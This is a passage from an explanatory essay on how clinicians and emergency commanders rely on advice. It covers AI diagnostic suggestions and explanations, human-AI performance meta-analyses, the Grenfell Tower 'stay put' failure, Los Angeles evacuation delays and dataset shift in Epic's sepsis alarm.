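| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were about equally accurate. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged over half of the mammograms. A hospital that checked only everyday accuracy might conclude that experience no longer mattered, because experience made a difference only when the AI was wrong.

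Experience also reduced reliance on the AI in the pathology experiment. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), experts with over 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five. This does not show that they were better at spotting errors, because they may have discounted good suggestions too. The mammogram results suggest more strongly that experience helps, because the very experienced radiologists did no worse than the others when the AI was right. They might have done worse if they had simply distrusted it, though they may also have needed its help less in those cases.

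Before these studies, researchers had mostly examined older kinds of clinical software. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera in which wrong advice from such software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The newer studies examine language models, which can produce fluent arguments for a wrong answer, and AI that makes its own errors. Researchers have also begun to test ways of limiting the damage.

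### Emergency rooms, intensive care and ordinary error rates

Recent studies in emergency and intensive care provide less evidence about wrong advice. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments read 20 chest X-rays, first alone and then with an AI's markings. Half of the patients had a collapsed lung, which was sometimes hard to see. In 211 of 339 readings (62%) where doctors had at first ruled out a collapsed lung, they ordered a CT scan after seeing the AI's alert. Doctors at every level of seniority ordered more scans.

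Every AI output in that study was correct, so the study cannot show whether senior doctors would have caught a mistake. About 30% of the paired answers also contradicted each other, which makes the exact figures doubtful. But the doctors' response suggests that ordering a scan is a useful middle option between following an alert and overriding it. A scan provides new evidence but involves some radiation and delay.

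For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud about complex intensive care cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The AI displays included recommended treatments, unusual features of the case and what other clinicians had done. Different kinds of information influenced different parts of the physicians' reasoning, such as resolving contradictions or considering alternatives. The researchers planted no errors here either. They point out that conventional AI may be most accurate on straightforward cases, where experienced doctors need it least.

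Experiments with planted errors measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how often it harms patients. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases, and Dratsch and colleagues put them in 30% of cases after the first ten. By contrast, the AI in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and pathologists' accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 (0.6%). If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and doctors adopt half of its errors, it misleads them in one case in 100. But doctors who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, so they could adopt a larger share of errors in practice than in an experiment.

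### Why explanations often fail

*AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate when Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave them advice from a systematically biased AI, and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. An explanation should let a doctor see when an AI has reached its answer for a bad reason.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people weighed the effort of checking an AI's explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI. In an emergency, checking also takes time that doctors may not have. Step-by-step explanations in one radiology experiment averaged 189 words, and just reading one would take about 45 seconds at 250 words a minute.

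Time alone does not solve the problem, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 doctors answering questions about skin disease. Each doctor answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources. The doctor had to rate whether each passage supported the answer before making a final decision. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 mistakes corrected and 23 right answers spoiled. What doctors did when they disagreed with the AI depended strongly on how they rated the passages:

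| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

These doctors had looked at the evidence, and 20 of the 46 had practised for at least ten years after their training. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. But doctors who were right faced wrong advice in only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control how convincing the passages were. Doctors who were already inclined to accept the advice may also have judged the passages more generously.

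The radiology experiment provides the best evidence in favour of explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with either no AI or one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists shown a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses gave no clear benefit. The effects were broadly similar for more and less experienced radiologists.

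Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find the AI's errors. When the AI's main diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 63% to 80% with the list and 25% to 31% with the plain diagnosis. The reasoning therefore protected them from wrong advice better than the list did, but no better than the plain diagnosis, which came with almost no explanation.

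Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not when the researchers compared only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. Radiologists were no less likely to accept a correct diagnosis when the reasoning behind it contained mistakes (94%) than when it was sound (91%).

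### How people decide to reject advice

Chen and colleagues asked 26 people, mostly researchers and technical staff, to think aloud while they made predictions with an AI's help. They found three kinds of intuition behind decisions to override it:

- **Intuition about the answer.** The person has a strong view of the right answer, and the AI disagrees. An emergency doctor may be sure that a patient is having a heart attack before reading the screen.
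- **Intuition about the evidence.** The person sees from the explanation that the AI has relied on something irrelevant or missed something important.
- **Intuition about the AI's limits.** The person knows that the AI is unreliable on cases of this kind, perhaps because it can't see a fact that matters.

Chen and colleagues use "intuition" more broadly than Klein does, to include general beliefs as well as recognition. Only recognition closely resembles a fire commander's fast judgement, and it deserves trust only if the person has learned from reliable cues and clear feedback. Doctors usually don't have time to judge the AI's evidence in an emergency, but they can learn the AI's limits before a shift and recall them in seconds.

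This account also helps explain why, in their experiment, participants followed more of the AI's wrong predictions when it showed how much weight it had given to each fact, a common type of explanation. Participants still had to work out for themselves how much each fact should have counted. They did better when they saw two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, because they could see whether the AI had made mistakes on cases like the present one. With these examples, they outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. The sample was small and included no clinicians making medical decisions.

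### People with AI compared with AI alone

Most of these experiments suggest that doctors do better with AI than without it, even if it sometimes misleads them. Whether they do better than the AI alone is a separate question. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields. Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new.

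Both use a measure called Hedges' *g*, which puts different tests on a common scale. Apart from a small correction, it is:

*g* = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If it is ten points, a *g* of −0.35 means that people with AI scored 3.5 points lower than the comparison group.

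| People with AI compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second row of the update rests on only 171 of its 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The two analyses still agree, although they cover different studies and generations of AI. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in its studies from 2022 and 2023, which is one reason for caution.

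Relative skill made a large difference. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis found a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. This fits the earlier worked example, in which overriding reduces errors only if the advice is wrong in more than half of the cases where it is overridden. That will be hard for people who are weaker than the AI. The benefit of a doctor's expertise therefore depends on how good the AI is, and the doctor's overrides may become less useful as the AI improves, even if the doctor's skill stays the same.

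GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer's experiment, and the doctors in Chanda's experiment did no better with the AI than the AI did alone. But in both experiments the AI received a neat description of the case, whereas in an emergency someone first has to find out what is wrong.

### Tools for calibrating trust

In studies of doctors facing planted errors, the best evidence is for **stated confidence**. In a second trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models.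 These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

A doctor can take in a red light in about a second, so this tool could work in an emergency if the other models respond quickly enough. However, the researchers had added the errors to ChatGPT's advice by hand, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. In practice, several models may make the same error, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer. The trial also cannot show how much of the benefit came from the traffic light and how much from the general accuracy figure. Showing people an AI's confidence in its own answer may help less. In the 2024 meta-analysis, it did not lead people using AI to outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone.

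**Training with feedback** lets people learn when an AI tends to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included feedback on the right answer. People with AI scored 0.12 higher than the better of people alone and AI alone in experiments with feedback, and 0.17 lower in those without. When the AI also explained its answers, they scored 0.30 higher with feedback and 0.31 lower without. Explanations may therefore mainly help people who can learn from results which ones to believe.

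No experiment in the reanalysis randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the apparent gains with feedback could be due to other differences between the studies or to chance. Feedback still suits emergency work, because doctors learn from it beforehand and have nothing extra to read during the decision. Emergency doctors often don't learn what happened to a patient for days, if at all. A hospital could instead have them practise on old cases, including ones the AI actually got wrong, and show them the correct answer after each one.

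**Showing where the AI fails** has less evidence behind it in medicine. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance on a control task. The similar past cases in Chen's experiment served much the same purpose, but someone with ten seconds has no time to study them. A short warning would be quicker to read. The pathologists' AI was trained on a single collection of breast cancer images, so its display could have flagged tissue of a kind not in that collection, if the software could recognise it. Without such software, the experts would need to know what the AI was trained on and notice for themselves when a sample was different.

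## Grenfell Tower: advice that assumed the fire would stay in one flat

A standing instruction can fail when someone changes the building it was meant for, much as the pathologists' AI could fail on unfamiliar tissue. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killing 72 people. No AI was involved. The standing advice to residents was to stay in their flats, and the London Fire Brigade did not withdraw it until more than an hour and a half after the fire had taken hold in the outside wall.

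### Why staying put was usually safer

British tower blocks have fire-resisting walls, floors and doors between flats, which should contain a fire long enough for firefighters to put it out. This is called compartmentation. If it works, a family three floors above a burning kitchen is safer behind a closed front door than in a stairwell that may fill with smoke. Grenfell had only one stairwell, and firefighters needed it too. The building had no general alarm or loudspeakers to tell everyone to leave, and the regulations did not require any. The Justice Gap reported that the advice to "stay put" applied to most of Britain's estimated 4,000 residential towers over 18 metres tall.

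The advice was prescriptive, and it was sound only while compartmentation kept a fire inside one flat. After a refurbishment between 2014 and 2016 added new cladding, a fire could leave a flat through the window, climb the outside and enter the flats above, bypassing the fire-resisting floors between them. The cladding panels were aluminium sheets bonded to a core of polyethylene, a plastic that melts, drips and gives off a lot of heat as it burns, according to the University of Southampton's *Why did it spread so quickly?* Vertical gaps within the cladding may also have helped the fire to spread.

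### From one kitchen to the roof

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) reconstructs the night from emergency calls, video and the evidence of residents and firefighters:

| Time | The fire | People and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 00:54 | A fridge-freezer is burning in Flat 16, on floor 4 | The tenant rings 999 |
| 00:59 | | The first two fire engines arrive |
| 01:09 | Fire has taken hold in the cladding | Firefighters begin searching Flat 16 |
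| 01:21 | Flames outside reach the top of floor 10 | Firefighters have put out most of the kitchen fire |
| 01:27 | Fire reaches the roof | |
| 01:30 | | 112 of the 297 people inside have left |
| 01:50 | Fire has spread across parts of two faces | 168 have left; the first commander hands over |
| 02:44 | | Assistant Commissioner Andrew Roe takes command |
| 02:47 | | The Brigade withdraws the "stay put" advice |

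Sir Martin Moore-Bick, the retired judge who led the inquiry, concluded that the need for a supervised mass evacuation was or should have been obvious at some point between 01:30 and 01:50. There were still 129 people inside at 01:50, and the advice did not change for another 57 minutes.

The firefighters in Flat 16 sensed that something was wrong before they knew what it was. The kitchen kept getting hotter as they sprayed water into it, and one of them, Charles Batterbee, thought, "this plan isn't working". They eventually got in and put out the flames around the fridge, then saw fire outside the window that their hose could not extinguish. Batterbee warned colleagues that the fire had jumped a floor. He later reported that the fire in Flat 16 was out, but this mattered little by then because the fire had spread beyond the flat.

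Some residents had already gone against the advice. Just after 01:00, Batterbee had told a woman at the entrance to tell her family on floor 13 to stay at home. Her husband had already gone up to wake their two children, and their son was soon outside, where he watched the kitchen window frame fall out.

### What the commander saw and what callers reported

Michael Dowden, a watch manager with 14 years' service, commanded the operation until 01:50, mostly from the grass below the burning side of the tower. Soon after 01:14 he noticed that the fire was spitting like burning magnesium and "wasn't behaving in a way that I would have expected". He asked for more fire engines six times in about 19 minutes, raising the total from four to 25. But he still believed that firefighters could bring the fire under control, and he had no clear plan for using the extra engines.

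Control-room staff, several miles away in Stratford, were learning from calls what was happening inside the tower. The first resident to ring after the original call lived on floor 22 and could smell smoke. The operator told her to stay in and keep her door shut. Less than four minutes later, a woman on floor 12 said that her kitchen was on fire and she could not breathe. By 01:50 the control room had received 87 calls, of which 37 came from inside the tower and concerned 23 flats. About 20 of the 37 were clearly from people who needed guidance to survive until firefighters could reach them. There had been four such calls during an earlier fatal fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block.

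These calls were probably the best evidence that compartmentation had failed, because they came from floors 3 to 23 and from different sides of the building. Brigade policy required the control room's information about trapped callers to reach the incident commander. The control room sent six messages about ten flats to a command vehicle at the scene, but the inquiry found that Dowden never learned how many people were trapped or where. He did not speak to the control room or ask the officer in the vehicle. He had put a colleague in charge of these calls without arranging for the information to reach him.

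He also had trouble getting information from inside the tower. A firefighter who found fire on floor 7 radioed him and got no reply. After 01:24 the officer running operations inside the tower could not get through because of heavy radio traffic. The police declared a major incident at 01:26 but did not tell the Brigade at the time. In the control room, operators were overwhelmed, and their supervisors seemed to have had no specific training in handling so many calls, according to the BBC's *Grenfell*.

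### Records that were out of date

The Brigade's electronic record of the tower had no floor plans, no tactical plan and the wrong number of floors. The Justice Gap reported that the information in it dated from 2009, before the cladding was added. At 01:14 a crew repeated the record's figure of 20 floors over the radio, although people were living on floor 23.

The inquiry did not blame Dowden's crew for failing to spot combustible cladding on a visit. It held that the Brigade could and should have asked the organisation that managed the tower what the cladding was made of. The answer should have alerted senior officers, since a Brigade presentation had already described fires of this kind.

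The gas company's maps were also out of date. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's second report (2024) found that they showed the pipe to the boilers but neither of the pipes to the flats. The error made no difference because the engineers who came to shut off the gas happened to know the true layout, which the inquiry put down more to luck than to good organisation. Dowden did not have the knowledge to correct the advice in the same way.

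### No condition for withdrawing the advice

Under national guidance, commanders were expected to have a contingency plan for evacuation in case "stay put" became "untenable due to unexpected fire spread". The Brigade's own policies also mentioned this possibility, but they did not explain how a commander would recognise it, and many senior officers told the inquiry that nobody had trained them to do so.

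In 2012, five years before the fire, Peter Cowup, a former head of operational policy at the London Fire Brigade, put out a draft that did not mention reversing the "stay put" advice if a fire spread rapidly. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54* reports that he told the inquiry evacuation had been a "blind spot". Inside Housing's *LFB officer unable to explain absence of key passages on stay put* reports that another officer could not explain why passages about the advice were missing from a policy he had helped to write.

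A usable condition would name something a commander can see, such as this invented example, "prepare to evacuate if fire on the outside climbs beyond the reach of the hoses". Dowden understood that his hose could reach four floors at most, and by about 01:20 the fire was affecting flats as high as floor 10. The rule would therefore have applied at least ten minutes before the earliest time in the inquiry's finding. However, such a rule is easy to devise after the event, and it would need checking against other fires to see how often it would cause needless evacuations.

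As in the kitchen call, the threshold for acting depends on how much harm each choice could do, but here it changes as the fire grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evacuating the tower causes 1 unit of harm, from falls and smoke, and that leaving people in their flats causes 50 if compartmentation fails. Evacuation is then better once the chance of failure exceeds 2%. In an ordinary kitchen fire the chance may be far below that, so staying put is better. But if smoke fills the stairs and evacuation would now cause 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20%. A commander who waits to be sure may find that evacuation has become much more dangerous.

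### No familiar fire to compare it with

Dowden noticed a mismatch, as the captain in the basement fire had. The captain could give a familiar order to get his crew out, but Dowden would have had to reverse the advice to everyone still in the tower, with no plan, alarm or training for doing so. He fell back on the usual response to a growing fire and called for more engines. He later said that by 01:27 his previous experience "had gone out of the window" and he felt helpless.

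The inquiry attributed the incident commander's failure to evacuate the tower to inadequate training rather than incompetence, and said "stay put" had become "an article of faith". Several officers with more experience or higher rank could see the same fire, and none of them advised him to evacuate. From this the inquiry inferred that he had met the Brigade's own standards. Their silence also suggests that experienced colleagues give little protection when none of them has met such a fire.

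Roe had no training in mass evacuation either, yet the Brigade withdrew the advice three minutes after he took command. By then the fire was on three sides of the building. Dowden had arrived at what looked like a routine kitchen fire and had to change his mind as it grew, whereas Roe saw a burning tower from the start.

### Whether the tower could have been evacuated

Firefighters and their representatives argued that they had faced an impossible task. In the London Fire Brigade's *Statement on the publication of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 1 report* (2019), Dany Cotton, who led the Brigade, blamed failures in the building's fire safety measures for "impossible conditions". The Fire Brigades Union, in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 1 report published*, called the inquiry's report "very unbalanced" and objected to making firefighters "scapegoats for political failure". Barbara Lane, a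 fire engineer who gave expert evidence to the inquiry, thought it unreasonable to expect a fire brigade to make up fully for combustible cladding, particularly when nobody had told it about the cladding.

Evacuation also posed serious practical dangers. Residents would have had to go down a single staircase while firefighters were climbing it. Dowden did not know which residents had disabilities or where they lived. At 01:30 he had only 30 firefighters, and the inquiry doubted that this was enough to help everyone out safely. By 01:50 about 114 were available, but only ten had the longer-lasting breathing apparatus suited to work high in the tower. As more firefighters arrived, conditions on the stairs were getting worse. The inquiry considered the stairs substantially free of smoke until about 01:50, although Lane described them as "smoke-logged" from 01:40, according to Inside Housing's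 *‘Stay put’ advice failed*.

Moore-Bick accepted that evacuation would have put residents and firefighters at risk, but he judged it better than telling people to stay. The stairs were wide enough for everyone to leave at once, and 77 people had come down them in the 15 minutes before 01:30. Firefighters could have knocked on doors, a few floors at a time. Operators could have told callers to leave and rung back earlier callers, although the Brigade did not normally do this. Loudhailers and the entry intercoms might have reached others. He thought prompt evacuation would probably have saved many more people, though not necessarily everyone.

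Moore-Bick's answer is convincing on the main point, because by 01:50 the reason for staying no longer applied. It is less certain how many people an evacuation would have saved. He acknowledged that he had no expert evidence on whether the commanders should have evacuated the tower. The people who had already got out also don't reliably show how the rest would have fared, since many of the earliest to leave lived on the lower floors.

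### What changed after the fire

The inquiry asked for what Inside Housing called a "plan B" for when "stay put" advice fails, but did not recommend abandoning the advice. The UK government's *Progress against the Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 1 recommendations, September 2021* (2021) reports that the Brigade had new policies on high-rise firefighting, mass evacuation and guidance for trapped callers, and that the Brigade said its staff had completed the training.

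National guidance took longer. The Home Office's *Evacuation guidelines for fire and rescue services during fire emergencies* (2024) has nine guidelines for evacuating all or part of a residential tower, and covers when to do it. Its writers had little research to draw on. The National Centre for Social Research's *Evacuation from fire in high-rise residential buildings* searched for studies from 1985 to 2020, found little robust evidence and very few studies from Britain, and did not identify any one strategy as right for every building.

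The Brigade has also improved its information about individual buildings and bought more powerful radios that connect to firefighters' breathing masks, according to Fire Safety Matters' *LFB accepts Grenfell Inquiry recommendations*. Its commanders have since ordered full evacuations quickly at other fires. This shows that they are now willing to override "stay put", which none of Grenfell's early commanders considered, but not whether they can tell which fires require evacuation. An unnecessary evacuation also carries risks. In 2025 the UK government was still publishing updates on the 2019 recommendations, including *Progress against the Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 1 recommendations, February 2025* (2025).

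### Slow evacuation orders in Los Angeles

In January 2025 the Eaton and Palisades wildfires killed more than 30 people in Los Angeles County and destroyed thousands of homes. The county commissioned McChrystal Group, a consulting firm, to review its warnings. The firm's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found problems mainly with procedures, staffing and alert software, not AI.

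Officials took 20 to 30 minutes to issue an evacuation order, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *Five lessons from the Los Angeles wildfire report on emergency alerts*, which lists outdated policies and staff shortages among the causes of delay. A fire advancing at a hypothetical 3 kilometres an hour would cover 1 to 1.5 kilometres in that time, so an order based on where the fire was when officials began drafting it would already be out of date when residents received it. Officials also had trouble locating the fire. Strong winds kept aeroplanes from surveying it, according to Los Angeles County's *Eaton Fire Synopsis of Findings and Timeline*.

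OPB's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that Los Angeles County had signed a contract for new alert software in November, and that only four staff members had trained on it when the fires began. Preparation had also fallen behind at Grenfell, where the records did not reflect changes to the building. Government Technology's *Tech Not at Fault in Fire Alert Failures, Company Says* reports that Genasys, the software's supplier, denied that a technical fault had caused the failure to send evacuation alerts to west Altadena, one of the areas in the path of the Eaton fire. Working software would not have removed the delay, because several leaders had to take part before an evacuation decision could reach the public.

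As at Grenfell, investigators had to ask what people close to the fire had told those in command. A later investigation by another firm, Citygate Associates, found more information about messages between field staff and the commanders. McChrystal Group's *Amendment to After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (May 2026), published 16 months after the fires, followed up on this information.

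## Sepsis alarms: a model that no longer fitted its hospitals

At Grenfell, the advice to stay put became out of date when builders changed the tower. In the spring of 2020, the patients in American hospitals changed within weeks, but a widely used sepsis alarm still relied on an AI model fitted to past patients' records. The alarm began to go off far more often.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Patients do better if they get antibiotics and fluids early. Each hour of delay is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).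 Sepsis develops over hours, so staff have more time than a pilot or a dispatcher. But a nurse with several patients and frequent alarms may have only seconds to decide whether each alarm deserves a closer look.

### How records become an alarm

The medical records company Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version is a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical model. It multiplies each fact in a patient's record, such as a pulse rate or a drug order, by a fixed weight. It then adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The standard formula is:

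score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...))

Each *x* is a fact about the patient, each *w* is that fact's weight, and *b* is a constant. Epic set the weights using records from three healthcare organisations. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of six or more set off an alarm. A hospital committee had chosen that threshold from the range Epic recommended. The alarm is descriptive advice, as it warns only of possible sepsis.

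### An outside test in Michigan

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays (7%). The model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 18%.

The researchers also measured how well the model ranked patients. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63.

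An alarm is most useful when staff would otherwise have treated the patient late. Of the 843 cases the model caught, only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find one such patient.

Epic's own figures were better. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis without showing when it began, and an early warning depends on the timing.

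All these stays ended before the pandemic, so COVID-19 cannot explain the poor results. The model may have been unsuited to Michigan from the start rather than outdated, since Michigan was not among the three organisations that supplied the original records.

### More alarms for fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alarms as COVID-19 arrived. They lined up the hospitals' records by the date of the first case:

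| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alarms per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Patients with an alarm each day | 9% | 21% | |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were absent. That alone would raise the share of patients with an alarm but not the number of alarms. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alarm, the original 953 alarms a day would have come from 14% of those who remained. The rise to 21% required another 410 a day, so more of the patients in hospital must have had high scores. Many had COVID-19, which can cause fever and fast breathing, as bacterial infections do. Epic had set the model's weights before the disease existed.

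Michigan paused the alarms in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alarms "spurious" in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. A co-author chaired the hospital committee that decided on the pause.

The evidence that the model had become less accurate is weaker. Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, and they point out that more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Many alarms may therefore have been for patients in real danger. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. Even an accurate alarm could have been of little use, however, because hospitals had designed their response to it mainly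 for bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics do not treat a virus.

### Different patients, practice and recording

Dataset shift occurs when a model performs worse because the data it now receives differ from the data its developers used. Finlayson and colleagues group the causes into changes in population, behaviour and technology. Their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives examples from many kinds of medical model.

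Patients may differ between hospitals. A model that predicted how rheumatoid arthritis would progress had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital but 0.74 at a public hospital that treated a different population.

Doctors may also change how they treat people. Predictions of heart disease became less accurate as more people took statins, probably because the drugs lowered their risk and the model did not account for this.

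Sometimes only the way data are recorded changes. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital switched software, because the new program stored the same measurements differently. Engineers could fix this by adjusting the data before feeding them to the model. Changes in billing can have a similar effect. After new American billing codes for sepsis were introduced, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. Hospitals had presumably begun to record milder cases, so a model trained on the old records would have learned from a different group of patients.

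### When the model follows the doctor

A model can look accurate because its data include signs of what doctors already suspect. Suppose a worried doctor orders a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood. The order enters the record and raises the patient's score, and an alarm then warns the doctor about sepsis. A later comparison of scores with diagnoses will count this as a success, although the doctor learned nothing from the alarm.

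Kamran and colleagues measured the size of this effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then tested the Epic model on progressively earlier scores:

| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
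|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance when its predictions could have given staff new information. Part of the drop may have occurred because a patient's record contains less information early in the stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and background information but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell between the last two rows, from 0.60 to 0.51. Less complete records might therefore explain about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, and the remaining 0.06 probably reflects its dependence on doctors' decisions.

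Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and reported better patient outcomes. This could be true even if the model mostly flags patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, since an alarm might prompt a nurse who did not know of the suspicion. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not lead to earlier antibiotics.

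The official time of onset can also make alarms look earlier than they are. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which developers often use to train these models. An alarm five hours before the patient met that definition would count as early, but it would come two hours after the clinicians would have started treatment.

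### Prompt responses and lower mortality

The results for another AI alarm, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), are more encouraging. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, which excludes some alarms that merely followed a doctor's decision. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (plausible range 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours, a relative reduction of about 19%.

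The figures are adjusted for how ill patients were, but they do not prove that prompt confirmation saved lives. Nobody randomly assigned patients to a fast or slow response, and researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. Nurses on a quiet ward can answer an alarm quickly and also give better care in other ways. Clinicians may confirm an alarm fastest when the signs are obvious, and those patients may be easier to treat. If staff hurried to the sickest patients, however, the figures could understate the benefit of prompt confirmation.

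Every patient in this comparison had an alarm, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened without TREWS. It also leaves out the effects of alarms on patients who did not have sepsis. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* comes closer to measuring the effect of having an alarm. It combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. That supports sepsis alarms in general, but a hospital still has to find out whether its own model works.

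### Epic's second version

In 2022 Epic released a second version of the model, which combines many small decision trees and can be trained on a hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the new model seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions.

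The model still behaves differently from one hospital to another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so a patient with a score of 20 would set off the alarm only in Michigan. Without a blood count, the model also gives no reliable score in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it before they had a reliable score.

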